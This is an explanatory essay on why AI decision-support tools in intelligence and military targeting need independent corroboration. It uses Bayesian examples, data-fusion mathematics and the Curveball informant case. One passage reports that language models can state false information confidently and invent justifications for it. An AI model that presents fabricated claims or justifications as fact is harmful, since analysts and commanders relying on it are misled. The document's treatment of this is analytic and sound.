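# Why AI decision-support tools need independent corroboration in intelligence and military analysis

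## What counts as a source and as corroboration

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person an analysis, prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use these systems to find objects in satellite images, merge reports from many sensors onto one map, propose targets and draft written assessments. Intelligence officers have long tried not to base a serious judgment on one report when a second, separate report is available. Applying that habit to AI takes care because it isn't obvious whether a system's output is a report in the usual sense, or what would count as a second one.

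### Three kinds of tool

In image detection, a computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures marks the objects it recognises in new ones. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, runs an image-detection programme called NGA Maven. NGA reports in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a description of its own work, that Maven produces large volumes of detections, which the agency feeds into other platforms.

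Maven Smart System takes in such detections. Despite its name, it is a different product, which the US company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes on paper printouts. The platform combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024. A detection appears as a yellow box around an object. The user can select it, compare the weapons available nearby and order a strike from the same screen. US forces have used the platform in the war with Iran.

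Large language models, which generate text from patterns learned from large amounts of writing, answer analysts' questions and draft reports. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he also described future software that would draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards but would not "do the thinking" for analysts. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing the first report as the work of AI alone.

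In practice, the tools are layered, with one tool's output feeding another. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS described language models that take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns over time. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed mostly American products and found vendors selling single tools that cover battlefield awareness, planning and prediction. A sentence in a draft assessment may therefore depend on a pattern that one model found in another model's detections from images, while the reader has only the sentence.

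### Where information comes from

A source here is where a piece of information originally comes from, such as a sensor, an intercept, a document or a witness. *AI and expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by the pseudonymous counterintelligence analyst Martin, divides intelligence work into sensing and sense-making. Officers do the sensing by recruiting people with access to foreign decision-making (human sources), photographing missile sites from space (imagery) and intercepting the communications of people plotting attacks (signals intelligence). An archived CIA page, *Intelligence cycle*, adds open sources such as foreign broadcasts, newspapers and books.

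Raw intelligence is the material collectors bring in, such as a picture, a transcript or an agent's account. Analysts translate it, compare it with what they already hold, judge it and write it up as finished intelligence for readers such as ministers and commanders. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, distinguishes products based on a single type of collection from "all-source" products, which draw on every available type.

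All-source work combines different types of source because they tend to fail in different ways. A camouflage net that defeats a camera does not stop a radio intercept, and an agent's lie does not alter a photograph. But sources of different types may still not be independent. The agent may have got his story from a newspaper, which got it from an official whose telephone the intelligence service is also tapping. Analysts call this circular reporting, in which one original report arrives by several routes and someone counts it as several reports.

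Two sources are independent when, given the truth, an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. The words "given the truth" are needed because two good witnesses to the same event will usually agree even without colluding.

Corroboration is support for a claim from a source that could have contradicted the claim and does not depend on the first source. Suppose an intercept indicates that a tank battalion has left its barracks. A clear photograph of the barracks, taken afterwards, might show the tanks still parked there, so a photograph of an empty yard supports the claim. A press article based on a leak of the intercept adds no support. The fact that the battalion often trains at this time of year adds little support, since it would be true whether or not the battalion had moved this week.

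### Rating the source and rating the report

NATO forces have a scale for recording some of this. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The scale descends from the Admiralty Code, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) trace to the 1940s. The labels below follow NATO's wording of January 2003, which Dragos posted for a research working group.

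| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The officer chooses the letter and the number separately, so any letter can go with any number. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is rated B2, while a report from the same source that nobody can compare with past behaviour is rated B6. A single grade would hide the fact that good sources are sometimes wrong and bad ones are sometimes right.

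To award the top rating of 1, the officer must be certain that the information comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject. If the officer cannot guarantee independence, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make the claim likely enough, the rating is 2. Ratings from 3 to 5 depend on how well the report fits the target's known pattern of behaviour, from no conflict (3) to flat contradiction (5). The letter F is for a source with no history, and *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) extends it to a source that has delivered nothing relevant before.

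AI output fits this scheme badly, starting with the letter. An agent earns a B because he has some access to what he reports on and his earlier reports proved accurate. A language model in an analyst's office usually has no such access. It reworks what other sources supplied, so a single letter for the model would cover both a well-placed agent and a social media rumour if both were in the file. Its past accuracy is also a poor guide once the setting changes. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston may not do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A new version of a model arguably starts at F, because it has no record to judge.

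The credibility number is also hard to assign. If a model summarises twelve reports on a missile brigade and concludes that the brigade has moved, an analyst who already holds those reports cannot mark the claim as confirmed, because the summary has no source outside them. Fit with known behaviour is weak evidence too, since a system that learned from earlier reporting tends to produce conclusions that resemble it. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* notes that doctrine tells officers to keep facts apart from interpretations, but a box labelled "launcher" looks like an observation even though it is already an interpretation of pixels.

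Image detection is a partial exception. A camera does have access to what it photographs, and if nobody else has opened the picture, the detection gives analysts new information. Even then, the source is the camera. The model is more like an interpreter, whose skill matters a great deal but whom nobody would count as a second witness alongside the speaker.

The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, by three writers who spent their careers in human intelligence, recommends managing generative AI like an agent. Users should pick a model for its record on the specific task, save the question they asked, note which parts of the answer they have corroborated, and check later whether it held up. Most of this advice works well for AI, and few offices seem to follow it. But models lack an agent's access to new information. A second meeting with an agent can produce a fact that nobody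 in the building knew, whereas questioning a model again without new material can expose a weak assumption or an invented detail but adds no observation of the world. Turning to a different model may not help much either, since the same essay cites research in which the outputs of several models converged.

### Evidence outside the inputs

AI output is derived information, so only evidence outside its inputs can corroborate it. Checking the output against those inputs is also useful, but it tests only the processing. An analyst who reopens an image may find that the "launcher" the software marked is a crane, and one who reads the reports behind a summary may find that none of them mentions the move it describes. These checks don't establish whether the image or the reports are reliable. If the launcher is a good plywood decoy, the software and the analyst will both get it wrong, but an intercept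 or a person who has stood next to it might reveal the decoy.

Platforms that merge data make outside evidence harder to find because they are designed to include every available source. Even with 179 feeds in a platform, though, an analyst can often find plenty of evidence to check a particular output against by identifying which feeds produced it. If a detection came from drone video alone, an intercept in the same platform can still contradict it. Once a language model has summarised the video and the intercept together, the intercept is no longer independent of the summary, and the analyst has to find evidence elsewhere or trace the summary's claims back to each source.

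All this requires a record of what went into each product. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes generated assessments that have the right layout and the right phrases about confidence but do not show which source supports which sentence. NGA has made some progress in marking its own products. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported that the agency labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and states whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. This gives a commander reason to ask questions but does not list the evidence he would need to answer them.

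The human analyst may also be less independent of the machine than he appears. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker explains that an NGA analyst first runs computer vision on an image, and that the software helps show which images deserve a look. The agency then feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI systems. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but because each influences the other, the analyst and the software shouldn't count as two separate sources.

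### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, the software marks a bus as a military vehicle, and the operator approves the label with a clear picture of the bus in front of him. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. Corroboration helps mainly with errors of commission. A rule that every proposed target needs a second source will not catch a launcher that the software never marked, because the check starts only when a target is proposed.

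The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* and warns in its comments on it that over-reliance is a particular risk when the output matches what the user already expected. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that language models can also present false information confidently and make up justifications for it.

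People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct machine advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. For example, an officer who saw the software mistake a bus for a tank last week ignores its correct report of a tank today. An organisation that teaches only suspicion of machines will make this mistake more common, so any rule about checking has to allow for the possibility that the machine is right.

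### One source among several

A person should treat AI output as one source among several and, before relying on it for anything serious, check it against evidence the system has not already used. This check is the more important part of the principle, because AI output is a source only in a loose sense. The ICRC asks for systems whose output users can cross-check against another source of information. It ties this to commanders' legal duty to assess information from all available sources, which it thinks they are unlikely to meet if they rely on one system's output alone to judge that an object is a lawful target.

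One doubt about the principle is that the human check may be less accurate than the software. NGA lists models that match or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects among Maven's achievements. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, recalls that the work began because people who watched screens for 16 hours a day got tired and distracted, and missed things. NGA's page gives no error rates, but if its claim is right, a checker who reads every picture and overrules the software wherever he disagrees replaces its judgments with his own less accurate ones. Without the software, most imagery would also go unread. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the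 company's pictures.

If a machine is more accurate than people at a task, that is a strong objection to having them redo it. It is a much weaker objection to corroboration, because a second source can be less accurate than the first and still be useful, provided that it makes different errors and nobody gives it an automatic veto. A machine may also be better at recognising a truck without being better at establishing who is in it or what it carries, which the picture may not show.

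The other doubt is whether there is time for corroboration. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, on an Army vision of units that make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. A targeting cell of about 20, the size CSIS gives for one Army corps in exercises with Maven Smart System, would have 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. Looking for a second source takes far longer, and a mobile launcher can drive away or fire in the meantime. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* contrasts machine-generated correlations that arrive in seconds with the hours or days an analyst may then wait for validation of the sourcing, coordination with other agencies or approval.

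Independent corroboration cannot sensibly be required for every label on every picture, and not all its defenders ask for that. Whitworth named targeting, warning and the safety of navigation as areas where a human may need to double-check the model. The ICRC observes that deliberately slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, so some of the delay from checking is a benefit. Merging data also saves time. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, the programme from which both Maven products grew, told an interviewer quoted by CSIS that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Some of the time saved could go to looking for reports that contradict the machine's output, though at a thousand decisions an hour it would go to more targets instead.

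## What probability theory says about agreeing sources

Probability theory can measure how much a second source adds to the first, if we know how often each source is wrong and how often both are wrong at once. The basic tool is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In an invented example, software scans pictures of 10,000 buildings, 2% of which are missile launch sites. It flags 90% of the launch sites and wrongly flags 5% of the other buildings. From these figures, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged building is a launch site.

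### One flag

Write $H$ for "this building is a launch site" and $E$ for "the software flagged it". Bayes' rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

where $P(H \mid E)$ means the probability of $H$ given $E$. The same formula with "not $H$" (written $\neg H$) in place of $H$ gives the probability that the flagged building is something else. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels $P(E)$ and leaves the rule in terms of odds:

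$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The first fraction on the right comes from the base rate, how common the thing sought is among the cases examined. Here the fraction is 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The second fraction is the likelihood ratio, how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18. Multiplying the two gives odds of 18 to 49, a probability of about 27%.

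Counting buildings gives the same answer. The software flags 180 of the 200 launch sites and 490 of the 9,800 other buildings, so 180 of its 670 flags, or about 27%, are right. Most flags are wrong because ordinary buildings outnumber launch sites by 49 to 1, so flagging even 5% of them produces more false flags than correct ones. In a district where one building in five was a launch site, about 82% of the same software's flags would be right. To judge how far to trust a flag, a commander therefore needs to know how common launch sites are as well as the vendor's accuracy figures.

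### A second flag

A second source multiplies the odds again by its own likelihood ratio. If it is as good as the first and independent of it given the truth, that ratio is also 18. The odds become 324 to 49, and the probability rises to about 87%.

Now suppose the second source sometimes just repeats the first. Perhaps its operator can see the first flag on the screen and, when the picture is unclear, goes along with it. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which the second source copies. In the rest it judges independently, with the same 90% and 5% rates. After a first flag, the likelihood ratio of a second flag is

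$$\frac{c + (1-c)\times 0.90}{c + (1-c)\times 0.05}$$

| How often the second source copies | Likelihood ratio of its flag | Probability of a launch site after two flags |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 87% |
| One time in ten | 6.3 | 70% |
| Half the time | 1.8 | 40% |
| Nine times in ten | 1.09 | 29% |
| Always | 1 | 27% |

A second source is meant to catch the first source's false flags, and even occasional copying weakens that check considerably. An independent source would repeat only 5% of the false flags, while a source that copies one time in ten would repeat 14.5%, nearly three times as many.

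A much worse source can be a better check if it is independent. An independent source that found only 60% of launch sites and wrongly flagged 10% of other buildings would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise the probability to 69%. The excellent source would raise it about as much if it copied one time in ten, and far less if it copied half the time. A human checker is independent in this sense only if he doesn't see the software's answer first.

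Copying makes agreement weaker evidence but does not weaken disagreement. If the second source clears a building that the first one flagged, it cannot have copied the first, so its assessment counts in full. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.95, and the probability falls from 27% to about 4%. More frequent copying makes such disagreements rarer but does not change these figures.

### Errors with a common cause

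Two sources can also share errors without any contact between them. Suppose that 196 of the 9,800 ordinary buildings look exactly like launch sites from above, because they are decoys or grain stores that happen to have the right shape. Every camera will flag them. Each source still wrongly flags 5% of ordinary buildings overall, so testing either one alone would reveal nothing unusual. But two flags now mean only a 44% chance of a launch site instead of 87%. A third or even a tenth camera wouldn't help much, because with 200 real sites and 196 perfect lookalikes, agreement among cameras can never raise the probability above about 51%.

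The trouble arises because "not a launch site" covers different kinds of building, such as barns and decoys. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) points out that two measurements can be independent given that a quantity has one exact value, yet dependent given only that it doesn't have that value. The cameras' errors may well be independent among barns alone and among decoys alone. But when the two are grouped together, a false flag from one camera makes it more likely that the building is a decoy, and therefore that the next camera will be fooled too.

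Being made in the same factory can have a similar effect. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) mentions a robot whose sensors all came from one of two factories. If nobody knows which, and one factory makes worse sensors, a fault in one sensor is a reason to doubt the rest.

Analysts need a different type of source to tell a lookalike from the real thing, which is also why missile-warning staffs want detections from sensors that work on different physical principles.

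### The price of requiring agreement

Suppose a staff acts only on buildings that both sources flag. If the sources are independent, false flags fall from 5% of ordinary buildings to 0.25%, or from 490 buildings to about 25. But detection falls from 90% to 81%, because each source misses some launch sites that the other finds. The staff misses 38 launch sites instead of 20.

For a bombing campaign near civilians, that trade may be easy to accept. People in a city within range of the missiles might prefer the opposite rule, which is to act when either source raises a flag. That would catch 99% of the launch sites but also produce about 956 false flags. We can calculate these numbers for both rules with probability theory, but choosing between the rules requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

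Analysts also don't need to rule out a building just because the second source clears it. The first source flags and the second clears 18 launch sites and about 466 ordinary buildings. Those odds are too low to justify a strike, but such a building might be worth photographing again.

Copying makes a second source look better than it is. If the second source copies the first half the time, requiring the two to agree loses only 9 of the launch sites that the first source found, compared with 18 if the second source is independent, but it leaves about 257 false flags instead of 25. An office that judged its second source by how rarely it failed to confirm a genuine target would prefer the one that copies.

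### Counting the same information twice

Tracking systems estimate quantities, such as a vehicle's position, and combining several such estimates is called data fusion. Take two estimates of how far along a road a vehicle is, each with a variance of 100 square metres. Variance is the average squared error, so each estimate is typically off by about 10 metres. If the errors are independent, the inverses of the variances add up:

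$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{50}$$

The merged estimate has a variance of 50 and is typically off by about 7 metres.

Suppose two headquarters made those estimates and sent them to each other. Each correctly merges the two and now holds an estimate with a variance of 50. Then they exchange results again. If each treats the other's estimate as new information, the computed variance drops to 25, and after five exchanges in all it is about 3. The real variance is still 50, because nobody has looked at the vehicle again. Engineers call this error double counting, and it is a numerical form of circular reporting.

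Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated a car and a truck that both track a van approaching a junction and repeatedly exchange and merge their estimates as though these were independent. The merged track is fairly good at first. But as double counting builds up, the computed uncertainty becomes so small that the software gives new measurements too little weight, and when the van turns, the track overshoots the corner. This was a single simulated run, though Forsling and colleagues describe the result as typical.

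They identify other causes besides exchanged data. Sensors may interfere with each other. Two trackers may also make the same assumption about how the target moves, so an unexpected swerve throws both off in the same direction, even if their errors were unrelated a moment before. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds the reuse of an existing map, since everyone who starts from the map inherits its mistakes.

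What should a system do when it doesn't know how far the errors go together? If the correlation between the two errors is $\rho$, the plain average of the two position estimates has a variance of $50(1+\rho)$. That is 50 if the errors are unrelated, 75 if the correlation is one half, and 100 if the errors are identical. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a cautious rule for such cases in 1997, called covariance intersection. For two estimates $\hat{x}_1$ and $\hat{x}_2$ with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, it is

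$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad \hat{x} = P\left(\frac{\omega\,\hat{x}_1}{P_1} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,\hat{x}_2}{P_2}\right)$$

The weight $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, and the system picks the value that makes $P$ smallest. Because the two weights sum to 1, shared information cannot count twice. If both variances are 100, $P$ is 100 whatever the weight, so adding the second estimate does not increase confidence. If the variances are 100 and 400, all the weight goes to the estimate with the smaller variance. Forsling and colleagues prove that $P$ never understates the real uncertainty, whatever the correlation, provided that neither of the original variances did.

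Covariance intersection is pessimistic. *State Estimation* (2026) faults it for treating all data as totally correlated, which discards any independent information in the estimates. That description fits the one-dimensional case, where the rule amounts to leaving the launch-site probability at 27% after a second flag. But when the correlation between two estimates is completely unknown, a system cannot safely report more certainty. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, prove that covariance intersection gives the optimal bound for two such estimates, though not necessarily for three or more.

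The cautious rule improves the estimate much more when the sources have different weaknesses. Suppose one sensor measures a vehicle's east-west position with a variance of 4 and its north-south position with a variance of 100, and a second sensor does the reverse. Covariance intersection merges them into an estimate with a variance of about 7.7 in both directions. That is twice the variance we would get if the errors were independent, but the estimate is now good in both directions, while each sensor alone is poor in one. This is perhaps the best mathematical argument for all-source analysis, because the gain doesn't depend on knowing anything about how the errors are related.

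Partial knowledge of the correlations also helps. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) treats the unknown correlations as a set of admissible possibilities and looks for a bound that holds for all of them, so ruling out some possibilities can tighten the bound. In the simplest case, the analyst knows exactly what the estimates share. The two earlier position estimates, with variances of 100, each carry 0.01 units of information (one divided by the variance). If 0.006 of that came from the same satellite fix in both cases, the analyst can add the two and subtract the shared part once. This leaves 0.014 units, or a variance of about 71. A record of where each estimate came from therefore lets the analyst improve on the variance of 100 without claiming the 50 that would be correct only if the estimates were independent.

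### Evidence gathered to support a suspicion

In Andrew Moore's example, the problem lies in the question put to the system. Moore, US Central Command's first AI adviser, gave the example in an interview published on the night of the November 2026 US midterm elections. The Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club retold it, crediting the Fars news agency. The retelling is openly hostile to the US military, and because both outlets carried the same text, they count as one source for what Moore said. But the example is hypothetical, so its logic does not depend on who tells it.

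A soldier suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may be linked to military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea rather than to test it. Within seconds, the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support him. The house may still be the wrong target, even if none of the items is made up, because the system left out evidence that didn't fit his suspicion.

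In a large enough store of phone records, vehicle sightings and camera footage, a search for signs of military use would return many supporting items for almost any house. Under Bayes' rule, finding them therefore barely changes the probability that a particular house is in military use. Suppose the search returns many items for 99% of houses in military use and 97% of houses that aren't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.02, and a suspicion that began at 2% stays at about 2%.

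Treating the items as independent gives far more certainty than any real suspicion deserves. If each of the 15,000 were only 1% more probable for a military house than for an ordinary one, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.01 to the power of 15,000, a number with 65 digits. Many of the items may also go back to one original report, as the Young Journalists Club article points out. Even if they didn't, together they would be nearly worthless, because the search kept only one side of the evidence.

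A selected pile can still contain strong evidence, such as a photograph of a missile being carried through the front door. Hardly any ordinary house would yield that photograph, however the soldier chose what to collect. The low likelihood ratio applies to the pile before anyone has read it, so somebody has to read it to find out whether it contains evidence that strong.

One simple test is to run the same search on fifty other houses in the district. If they also produce about 15,000 items each, the result for the suspected house means nothing. If they produce a few hundred, it deserves a closer look. An even better test is to ask a question whose answer could count against the suspicion, such as whether the truck belongs to a family living in the street. According to the article, Moore himself told another interviewer in October that the time AI saves should go to human judgement, and he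 wants people to be able to examine the chain of evidence and weigh independent sources before they decide.

### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

The soldier's search works like a source that answers yes whatever the truth is. Philosophers of science have modeled such sources to test the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, state the thesis in terms of measurement. Positive results from several independent instruments should confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from a single one, but this isn't always true.

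The exceptions arise when nobody knows how good the sources are, so that each report is evidence about the source as well as about the world. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* models an unreliable instrument as one that answers at random. Suppose a source has a 30% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it flags buildings at random, one time in ten. With the same 2% base rate, one flag from each of two such sources raises the probability of a launch site to 36%. Two flags from the same source, on separate looks, raise it to 47%. A source that answered at random would seldom flag the same building twice, so the repetition is evidence that the source is reliable.

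Claveau (2013) objected to the randomness, arguing that an unreliable source more plausibly has a systematic bias. Suppose the figures stay the same, but the one-in-ten chance is now the chance that an unreliable source is the kind that always says yes. Two flags from the same source then give only 10%, the same as one flag, while two separate sources still give 36%. Changing only the meaning of "unreliable" shifts the advantage heavily toward variety.

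For image detection, Claveau's version seems closer to the truth. Software that mistakes a crane for a launcher will normally do so again when given the same picture. Language models generate words partly at random, so an error in one answer may not appear in the next, but an error learned in training will keep recurring.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the biased sources and still found exceptions. These concern a different kind of variety, which is whether the reports describe the same sign of the thing sought or different signs. In one of their examples, adapted here to launch sites, a source that is 75% likely to be reliable looks for signs such as a guard post or a large generator, each visible at a third of launch sites and at 1% of other buildings. Before any report, the building has a 50% chance of being a launch site. A report of a guard post raises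 this to 79%. If the same source reports the guard post again, the figure stays at 79%, but if it reports a generator instead, the figure falls to 67%. Few launch sites show both signs, so the second report raises the probability that the source is biased and sees signs everywhere, from 39% to 67%.

This result matters for language models that draft assessments, because a paragraph listing several different indicators looks like varied evidence. If one language model found all of them, a reader who doesn't know its error rate may have grounds to trust the longer list less. In the same model of evidence, however, two sources with wholly independent reliability always confirm more than sources with wholly shared reliability. That pattern has exceptions when independence is only partial, and Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

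In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes allow a biased source to say no sometimes and a reliable one to make random mistakes. Repeating the same test can then work better than varying the tests. Whether it does depends only on how diagnostic the biased and unbiased versions of the test are, and not on how likely the source is to be biased.

These exceptions do not weaken the case for corroboration much. When the error rates are known, as in the launch-site example, less copying always makes agreement stronger evidence. But the exceptions are a reason to test a detector on buildings whose use is already known before relying on its agreement with other sources. Bovens and Hartmann include this kind of calibration among the strategies they compare.

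### How dependent the sources really are

Every calculation above needs a figure for dependence, whether it is the copying rate, the number of lookalikes or the correlation between two errors. Probability theory cannot supply this figure, and assuming it is zero is often wrong. Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that errors are routinely not independent when several machines observe the world together, which is where people most want to combine sources.

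How often two sources agree is not much help in telling whether they are independent. In the launch-site example, independent sources would agree on about 90% of all buildings, mostly because both would pass over the same ordinary ones. If one source copied the other half the time, they would agree on about 95%, and an office might take that higher rate for a sign of quality.

The difference is clear only in cases where the first source is known to be wrong. An independent second source would repeat 5% of the first source's false flags, while one that copies half the time would repeat more than 52%. Measuring this requires finding out what the falsely flagged buildings really were, perhaps by sending a person to look, which is feasible on a test range but difficult in a war. Researchers have measured shared errors between AI models on questions with known answers, but a rate measured on one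 set of questions or pictures may not hold for another, and is even less likely to hold when an opponent is building decoys. If an analyst knows only that the second source copies between 10% and 90% of the time, the probability could be anywhere from 29% to 70%, and further calculation from the two flags cannot narrow that range.

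## Official inquiries into errors before today's AI

Two sources can agree because they share an error, and the people relying on them may have no way of knowing it at the time. Investigators sometimes discover the error later by interviewing everyone involved, replaying recorded data and tracing each report to its origin. This section draws on official records of failures that did not concern machine learning. They involved a human informant, missile-warning computers and two air-defence systems whose software followed rules that engineers had written.

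### An informant called Curveball

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment for senior officials, the US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Until then they had said only that it could have them. They made the new judgment largely because they believed Iraq was producing germ-warfare agents in mobile laboratories. That belief rested almost entirely on the account of one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. He had made the story up, as a US presidential commission detailed in 2005.

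Curveball wanted asylum abroad, and the foreign intelligence service that questioned him would not give American agencies direct access to him. It passed what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's human-intelligence agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. These reports could not corroborate one another because they all came from one man, yet the analysts' wording hardened. In December 2000 they wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 they judged that Iraq was still producing at least three. By September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units.

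Nobody established who he was. Defense HUMINT officials saw their service's role as passing information along and left the checking to analysts. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but they couldn't find out from their desks whether he had held the job he described.

The agencies attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources: Curveball and three others, who had each supplied a single report. The first was another asylum seeker, who withdrew his statement in 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT issued a warning in May 2002 but never recalled his report. Analysts were using his report again by July, and the estimate included it. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

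In December 2002 an aide to the CIA's deputy director listed the reasons for believing Curveball, whose account was detailed and technical. Other intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation. American contractors had reproduced his design, and it worked. The other asylum seeker had also reported that Iraq filled munitions from a mobile facility.

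Most of these facts would have been almost as likely if he were lying. A chemical engineer can describe a workable fermenter without having seen one on a trailer, and the building's existence showed only that he knew about it. A CIA officer who dealt with the foreign service also argued, at a heated meeting that month, that the confirmations showed he had been to the place, not that he knew of any weapons work there, and that he might have taken some details from published material. The military documents were better evidence, but they showed that Iraqis had discussed the idea, not that they had carried it out.

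Satellite imagery, a different type of source, had already contradicted him. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images of the site he described showed a wall across the path the trailers supposedly used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to fool satellites. When imagery failed to show mobile equipment at a place the other asylum seeker had named, they concluded that Iraq was hiding it. The CIA told a senior policymaker that years of fruitless UN searches indicated how well hidden the laboratories were. This reasoning violates Bayes' rule, because if finding a laboratory would have raised the probability that they existed, failing to find one had to lower it, at least slightly.

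The analysts had reason to fear deception, though. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US agencies had estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of suspicious imports, and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected. Iraq then admitted to 30,165 litres. Kamil also disclosed previously unknown details of Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX, and in 1998 American tests on fragments of an Iraqi warhead found traces of VX. The tests corroborated Iraq's earlier VX work, but no comparable evidence ever supported Curveball's claims.

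Some CIA officers had doubts. One division chief recalled that at a lunch in the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service told him Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed this on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that other reporting supported the assessment. He told the commission he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". His account of what he later told his superiors conflicts with theirs, and the commission did not fully resolve the dispute. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him about the doubts.

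After the invasion, US troops found two trailers. Officials showed Curveball photographs of them, and he picked out parts that he said resembled those he had described. The CIA then presented the trailers as evidence of a weapons programme, so Curveball was helping to confirm his own story. The trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. Travel records later showed that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. CIA officers did not question him until March 2004, when he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May, about three years after the satellite pictures had first contradicted him.

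The commission criticised managers but put most of the blame on the prevailing assumption that Iraq must have such weapons, which made one man's word seem sufficient. It doubted that the agencies should have based so broad a conclusion on one source they had never had access to, even if they had no particular reason to distrust him. It also found that the agencies could not electronically trace which finished papers relied on which reports. Under US analytic standards adopted since then, analysts are asked to describe their sources, but the tracing problem would return if an AI tool generated an assessment without linking its sentences to sources.

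The same estimate contained two other errors. Three reports of an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger all traced back to forged documents, one of which dated a meeting Wednesday, 7 July 2000, although that day was a Friday. In the second case, imagery analysts saw signs that some trucks were possibly moving chemical munitions. Weapons analysts took the number of sightings as evidence of large shipments, and inferred from these that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production. The "possibly" was lost when the finding passed from one team to the other, which can also happen when one AI tool summarises another's detections.

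### Missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

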